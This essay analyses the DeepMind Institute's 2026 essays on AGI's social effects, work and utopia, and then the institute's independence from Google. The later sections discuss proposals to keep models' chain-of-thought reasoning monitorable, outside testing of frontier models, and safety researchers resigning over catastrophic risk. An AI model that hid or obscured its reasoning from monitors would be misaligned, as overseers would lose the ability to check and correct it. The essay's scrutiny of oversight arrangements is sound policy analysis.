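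Sharing AI widely also conflicts with keeping it safe. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, and Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. Restrictions like these keep powerful AI away from some attackers, but also from hospitals and schools. A sensible compromise would be to restrict the most dangerous models and share slightly older ones widely, since basic uses such as teaching fractions don't require a frontier model.

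A deeper objection is that access to AI may not make up for the losses it causes. If a country earns much of its foreign income from call centres, and foreign companies replace them with AI, free chatbots for its citizens won't bring that income back. Only money or new industries would help then, and those are the hardest things to persuade other countries to provide.

### What do people get from work besides money?

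Even if AI's benefits were shared generously, some fears about it would remain. Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that these fears are about losing agency and purpose, which medical progress wouldn't restore. The institute's essay *What is work for?* covers the part of this problem related to wellbeing and jobs.

The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog name four goods of work other than money: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. A commentary on their paper from IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, distinguishes paid work from "work" in the broad sense of any human activity. The distinction is useful because none of the four goods requires a wage. Most of Britain's lifeboat crew members are volunteers, and they can become very skilled, save lives, belong to a close group and earn their town's respect.

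A paper also called *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) measures how common such motives are. Julian Jacobs, who co-wrote the institute's essay on economic policy, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. A third of the workers valued their job mainly for its own sake. Nearly a quarter worked mainly for social reasons, 17% for status, and just over a quarter for money.

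About three-quarters of workers therefore worked mainly for reasons other than pay. These motives were spread evenly across income groups and between white-collar and blue-collar workers, which suggests that professionals are not the only people who care about their work for its own sake.

Yet a majority said they would leave their job if they received their current salary as a guaranteed income. Only a fifth would stay even if the guaranteed income were as much as 120% of their salary. These answers can be consistent, because someone may enjoy their colleagues' company and still prefer to have the same money without a manager, and with time to find company elsewhere. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI causes a shock to employment, but might not make up for the other things people lose.

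The survey asked people to predict their own reactions to an unfamiliar situation, so its figures are only a rough guide. Respondents may also have imagined leaving work while everyone else stayed. If most people left, it would be easier to find company on weekdays, but perhaps harder to win respect, since fewer people would have a job title.

Gabriel (2026) reviews evidence about people who already live without paid work in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*. The review covers unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses, in countries that include China, India and the Gulf states. It finds that three things affect how well people do:

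- whether they left work by choice, and how much control they have over their lives in the long run;
- whether they can get work's other benefits elsewhere, for example from volunteering, hobbies or jobs that the state provides;
- what their society thinks of people without work, and how well its safety net protects them.

In a 2014 study of German data, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. They had no job before or after, so the most likely explanation is that they no longer felt they were failing to do what society expected of them. If the same is true after AGI, governments could do some good just by no longer treating people without jobs as failed workers.

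None of these groups closely resembles a society after AGI. Retirees can look back on a career, and lottery winners still live among people who work. Nobody has studied a generation of twenty-year-olds who don't expect anyone to ever need their labour.

Some goods of work also seem easier to replace than others. Chess players still enjoy excellence and community, even though computers have beaten the best players for decades. Contribution is harder to replace. A volunteer who teaches children to read may find it less satisfying once a free AI tutor does it better, and people can usually tell when somebody has invented a task to keep them busy. Care and friendship are likely exceptions.

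Korinek and Juelfs (2022) see a role for policies that encourage work when a job benefits others in ways the worker ignores. In the long run, though, they suspect that society would do better to supply these benefits in other ways. In *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, however, Collier (2026) expects and fears that relationships will replace work as people's main source of identity and meaning, a role relationships had before industrialisation. A job can give someone standing among strangers for their skill. In a society built on relationships, birth, charm and connections would probably count for more, and someone disliked by their neighbours would have fewer places to go.

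Tyler Cowen, an economist, predicted nearly the reverse when he spoke at Google DeepMind in July 2026. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), he doubts that AGI is a well-defined concept but accepts that AI will be very powerful. He expects many jobs to still need people while total leisure increases. In the excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *My talk at DeepMind* (2026), he says people will struggle to deal with all the meaning in their lives and predicts "a kind of exhaustion." He says AI has already made him busier.

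This may well be true of people like Cowen, who can choose their projects and have an audience for them. It is much less convincing for someone whose employer has just replaced them. Gabriel's first factor, whether people leave work by choice, explains a good part of the disagreement.

### A utopia with humility

Cave asks what sort of society people should want from AGI. People often debate AGI as a choice between two futures, which Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, describes as a grand Silicon Valley utopia and a disaster beyond comprehension. Cave thinks averting disaster isn't enough and people also need visions of utopia. But after the turmoil of the twentieth century, he wants these visions to be pragmatic and to combine hope with humility.

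The collectivisation of Soviet farming shows what utopianism without humility can do. In the early 1930s the government forced peasants onto collective farms as part of its plan for a socialist society. It kept seizing grain as harvests failed, and millions of people starved. The planners were certain about their goal, accepted enormous suffering for the sake of future generations, and punished people who reported that the plan wasn't working. Punishing these people was perhaps the worst mistake, because it prevented the planners from correcting the others.

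In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper rejected attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, and preferred small reforms that people can test and reverse. He wanted reformers to fight the most urgent evils rather than pursue an ideal. Cave's humility seems close to Popper's caution, but Cave hopes for more, because he wants AGI to help establish the conditions for human flourishing.

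A government can provide conditions for flourishing, such as health care, education and free time, without deciding what people should do with them. This gives people with very different ideas of a good life something to agree on, though they may still dispute some of the conditions. For example, parents disagree about whether a religious school helps a child to flourish or does the opposite.

Humility could also affect institutions. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes several ways for civilisation to keep its options open, such as preventing autocracy after AGI, delaying decisions about how to govern space, and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. For example, a treaty on AGI could expire after ten years unless its members voted to renew it. One drawback is that opponents of a temporary treaty could wait for it to expire.

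In *Every Era Gets Its Utopia. Ours Comes With an App*, Crouch (2026) argues that utopias exist mostly to legitimise the present by describing a possible future. A company could, for example, promise abundance to make today's job losses seem justified. This is a serious objection to any vision that asks people to wait, but it is weaker against one that leads to demands people can make now. A good test of Cave's principles is therefore whether they help anyone choose between real policies.

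Alaska pays its residents an oil dividend without requiring anything in return. A 2005 law in India guaranteed rural households up to 100 days of paid manual work a year if they asked for it. If AI replaced many workers and a government could afford only one of these policies on a large scale, it would have to choose between giving people money and guaranteeing them paid work.

Humility seems to favour the dividend, because it lets people decide how to spend their time. But humility could also favour the job guarantee, because nobody knows how a society would cope without work, and it is risky to let the habit of working disappear before finding out. Hope doesn't settle the choice either, because one hopeful person looks forward to freedom from labour and another to useful work for everyone.

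Most people in Jacobs's survey would take the money, but a sizeable minority would miss their jobs. Gabriel's review suggests that both groups would do better if they could choose. A government might therefore pay everyone a dividend and offer a smaller number of voluntary public jobs. These jobs would be meant to give people a sense of contribution, so they would have to be useful.

Cave's principles are more helpful on how to introduce such a policy. They favour trying each scheme in different districts, without making either compulsory or permanent, then comparing people's wellbeing after a few years and changing course if the results are bad. But a trial might show that the dividend makes people freer and the job guarantee makes them less lonely. The government would then have to decide which matters more, and the principles of humility and hope don't settle that.

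## How independent is the institute, and does its work bind Google?

The institute isn't independent of Google in its ownership or leadership, though its authors seem to have a good deal of freedom. Their essays are not company policy, so Google doesn't have to follow Cave's recommendation of humility to the builders of AGI, for example. There is no public evidence that anything they have published binds the company.

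### Ownership, money and editing

The DeepMind Institute calls itself a platform, and it doesn't appear to be a separate organisation. Its website is on Google DeepMind's domain and uses Google's privacy policy and terms of use. The home page lists no outside funder, board of trustees or editorial rules. Google presumably funds the institute, at least by paying the salaries of its directors and most of its authors, but no budget is public.

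Legg, the managing editor, works for the company whose products many of the essays discuss. It isn't known how he chooses essays, whether Google's lawyers review them, or whether he has ever turned one down because it would embarrass the company. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research papers and introduced a six-month embargo on those it considered strategically important to generative AI. Nobody has said whether similar rules apply to the institute.

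Few of the authors are complete outsiders, and Cave is the clearest example of one. Bratton has an academic career elsewhere, but the essay by Bratton and colleagues lists him as a visiting researcher on a Google team.

### The disclaimer

A note on the home page describes the essays as "conversation starters" that reflect their authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view." This lets the authors recommend things that Google's management would not approve, without committing Google to follow their recommendations. If the company released a Gemini model next year that looped through its layers fifty times before writing a word, critics could use Shah and Dragan's essay to make a good argument against it, but Google would not have broken a promise.

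The disclaimer is least convincing when Hassabis is the author, because he chairs Google DeepMind. Governments and competitors will reasonably treat his proposals as a sign of what Google might accept.

### Informing, committing and lobbying

The institute could use an essay to inform public debate, commit the company to something, or press for a law. It needs nobody's permission to inform debate, and it already does so fairly well. The press widely covered the cheating mathematicians, and Neely turned the essay on societies of agents into advice for company boards.

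A commitment by Google requires someone with the authority to make it to adopt a policy, such as a new version of the Frontier Safety Framework, or sign an agreement. A company's official statements about its products can also have legal force, because US regulators may treat false ones as deceptive. An essay that disclaims official status is a much weaker basis for a deception case.

An institute essay would probably have the most power if it argued for a law, because a law would bind Google whether or not Google agreed. But someone would have to persuade legislators, and Google's lobbyists may be pressing them for a different outcome. For example, an economist could use an institute essay to recommend a tax on computing power while Google's lobbyists opposed it, and neither would be breaking any published rule.

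### The recommendations and Google's conduct

The table compares some of the main recommendations with what Google has done in public.

| Recommendation | Google's public conduct | No public evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Cap opaque serial depth, or prove that a less transparent model is equally monitorable | Google DeepMind researchers published a way to measure depth and applied it to open Gemma models | A cap that applies to Gemini |
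| Have an outside body test frontier models, eventually with the power to keep them off the market | Google used outside testers for Gemini 3 and signed the voluntary White House Accord | An agreement to let outsiders block a Google release |
| Prepare policies for severe economic disruption | Google employs the economists who study them | A promise to support or pay for any of them |

Google has done most on readable reasoning, but mainly through research. It may well monitor everything Gemini writes while it thinks. Outsiders can't easily check whether that reasoning is still readable, because in May 2025 Google replaced the raw chain of thought it showed developers with summaries. There are commercial reasons for hiding the full text, since competitors could train their models on it.

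Google's release decisions look more cautious than they did in early 2025. Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon two weeks after the institute launched, which is consistent with Hassabis's concerns. But the institute probably had little influence on that decision, because the Frontier Safety Framework already covered such decisions and Google must have begun testing the model well before the institute launched.

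### Who runs Gemini

None of the three directors manages Gemini from day to day. Hassabis did until 5 August 2026, six weeks before the launch. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini's development and frontier research, and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the reorganisation followed model delays and several high-profile departures.

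In their messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis present the change as a way to do two jobs at once. Hassabis wanted time to help shape how AGI affects the world, while still advising Kavukcuoglu. Pichai wrote of Google's work on AI products and models that "we have to accelerate all this work". He wasn't replying to Amodei, who called for a slowdown five weeks later, but his statement contrasts with Legg's view that slower releases were worth considering.

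Google also had strong commercial reasons to hurry, which made each extra month of safety testing expensive. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its promised June release and then another date in mid-July, while Google's models trailed the best American ones on tests of intelligence and coding.

Shah and Dragan are probably closer to these decisions than the directors, because they work on the safety of Google's models. They can argue for readable reasoning directly with colleagues, which may matter more than anything they publish. But Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that Google was moving another safeguard away from the models that summer, by transferring its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, the part of the company that deals with governments. Critics feared that the team would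 lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

### DeepMind's earlier attempts

DeepMind has tried to secure outside or independent oversight several times since Google bought it in 2014. The founders made a ban on military use a condition of the sale, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese profile of one of the company's philosophers. Google also agreed to an ethics board. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, reported that a legal agreement would give this board control of any AGI technology DeepMind created. Google never published the members' names, so the public couldn't tell whether the board was doing anything.

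DeepMind's health division had a more open arrangement. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of Independent Reviewers, unpaid public figures who could examine its work with British hospitals and publish what they found. DeepMind announced their first annual report on its blog in the summer of 2017, around the time the UK's data protection regulator ruled that a London hospital trust had broken the law when it shared patients' records with the company. The panel was probably the most independent of these bodies, but it ended after DeepMind announced in 2018 that the health team would move into Google.

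DeepMind Ethics & Society, which opened in October 2017, resembled the institute most closely. The Verge (2017) reported that the group would publish research on bias, the economic effects of automation and the values of intelligent systems. It had eight full-time staff and six unpaid outside fellows, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and planned to grow to about 25 full-time staff within a year. One of its academic partners was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which Cave led at the time. DeepMind no longer seems to run Ethics & Society as a separate group, although the institute now works on some of the same questions.

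In the most ambitious attempt, DeepMind's leaders negotiated for years over a legal structure that would have made the company more independent of Google. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a board of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

The ban on military use also failed. According to 虎嗅网's profile, Google has agreed to let the US military use its AI for "any lawful government use", contrary to the 2014 condition. Kanchwala (2026), in *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience*, reported in July that Alex Turner, a safety researcher, had left Google DeepMind over its deal with the Pentagon, which he said lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. About 600 employees had reportedly opposed the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes spending months asking people with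 strong reputations in AI ethics and safety to act, and nearly all declined.

Google could argue that elected governments, not a company's researchers, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable, and the exact wording of the 2014 condition isn't public. Still, this is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes the institute's essays will restrain Google, because a condition of a sale is a much stronger commitment than an essay with a disclaimer. None of the essays the institute had published by the end of October was devoted to military AI.

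### Similar groups at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's internal AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI. *Departing OpenAI leader says no company is ready for AGI* (The Verge, 2024) reported that the team was winding down as its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI "nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world wasn't either. He also gave reasons for leaving that apply to researchers at any company. OpenAI's review of publications made it hard for him to write about everything he thought important, and he found it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there.

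The Anthropic Institute is the closest equivalent to the DeepMind Institute. Anthropic created it in 2026 under co-founder Jack Clark by combining existing teams that studied AI's dangerous capabilities and its social and economic effects. It has its own research staff, whereas the DeepMind Institute looks more like a magazine, with an editor and contributors who have other jobs.

That affects what each can study. Anthropic's economists can analyse how people use Claude, which outsiders can't do without the company's help. Google's researchers have similar access, as their study of AI in science showed, but they have it as employees. No public arrangement would give an outside author like Cave the same data. An institute that gave its contributors access to Google's data and let them publish whatever they found would add much more to public knowledge than one that only invited them to write.

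Neither institute appears to have published rules on who can block a piece from being published. Anthropic's researchers also work for a company with a stake in their conclusions, so having more staff and data doesn't make their institute more independent.

### Reactions to the launch

Few named outsiders publicly praised or attacked the institute itself. In the launch report, Curi quoted Manyika and Legg but no independent expert. *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* described the institute as a new outlet for Hassabis's campaign to prepare society for AGI, which is fair, since he wrote one of the launch essays. Karpf and Trent were not writing about the institute, but their objection to self-regulation by AI companies also applies to it, since it has three Google directors.

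The company drew sharp criticism from people who had recently left it. On 15 September, the day before the launch, Kanchwala's *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All* (2026) reported that Bilal Chughtai had announced his resignation from Google DeepMind, where he worked on AGI safety and alignment. Life.ru's *Эксперт по безопасности ИИ ушёл из Google DeepMind из-за страха за человечество* (2026) says he had left in July and was only now explaining why, which makes the timing less striking.

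Chughtai thinks AI's capabilities are improving faster than researchers' ability to align it with what people want, and that humanity may be running out of time to avoid a catastrophe. He called on AI companies to race less, be more open and coordinate on a pace that society can absorb. He planned to help more people work on reducing catastrophic risks.

Josh Engels, another member of the safety staff, had left to join METR about three weeks before his own announcement. He had enjoyed his job and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He worried most that companies were trying to build self-improving AI before anyone knew how to do so safely.

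In Kanchwala's account, neither man accused Google DeepMind of suppressing research. Both wanted much the same things as some of the institute's authors, and their disagreement seems to be about where a person can do most to achieve them. Engels chose an organisation that examines several companies' models, which suggests that he saw some value in working outside those companies.

### Access and conflicts of interest

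As insiders, Shah and Dragan understand how Google trains its models and which safety measures its engineers would find workable, while outsiders would have to guess. Paglieri and his colleagues, also insiders, could run a hundred agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro and examine everything the agents wrote. Their study is also the best evidence that Google's researchers can publish unflattering results about the company's own model.

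One published study that embarrasses Google doesn't show how many others stayed private. Suppose Google's researchers finish ten sound studies of Gemini, five favourable and five unfavourable. If Google publishes all the favourable studies but only two of the unfavourable ones, five of the seven published studies will favour Google, even though each is accurate. Readers who check the reasoning in a published essay still can't tell whether others were withheld.

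The conflict of interest also varies with the subject. Google has little at stake in Cave's ideas about utopia, but much more in who pays for a negative income tax or how strict a testing body should be with its models. Readers have most reason to be sceptical of recommendations that would suit Google, and can give an author more credit for one that would cost it money. Shah and Dragan's proposal does well by this standard, because a cap could drive customers away from Gemini.

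Google could make the institute more credible without giving up control of its products. It could publish the editorial rules and appoint an outside editor who can accept essays the directors dislike. It could also reply to the main recommendations, as the British government normally does within two months of a parliamentary committee's report. Google wouldn't have to agree with Shah and Dragan, but it would have to say whether Gemini will have a cap and, if not, why.
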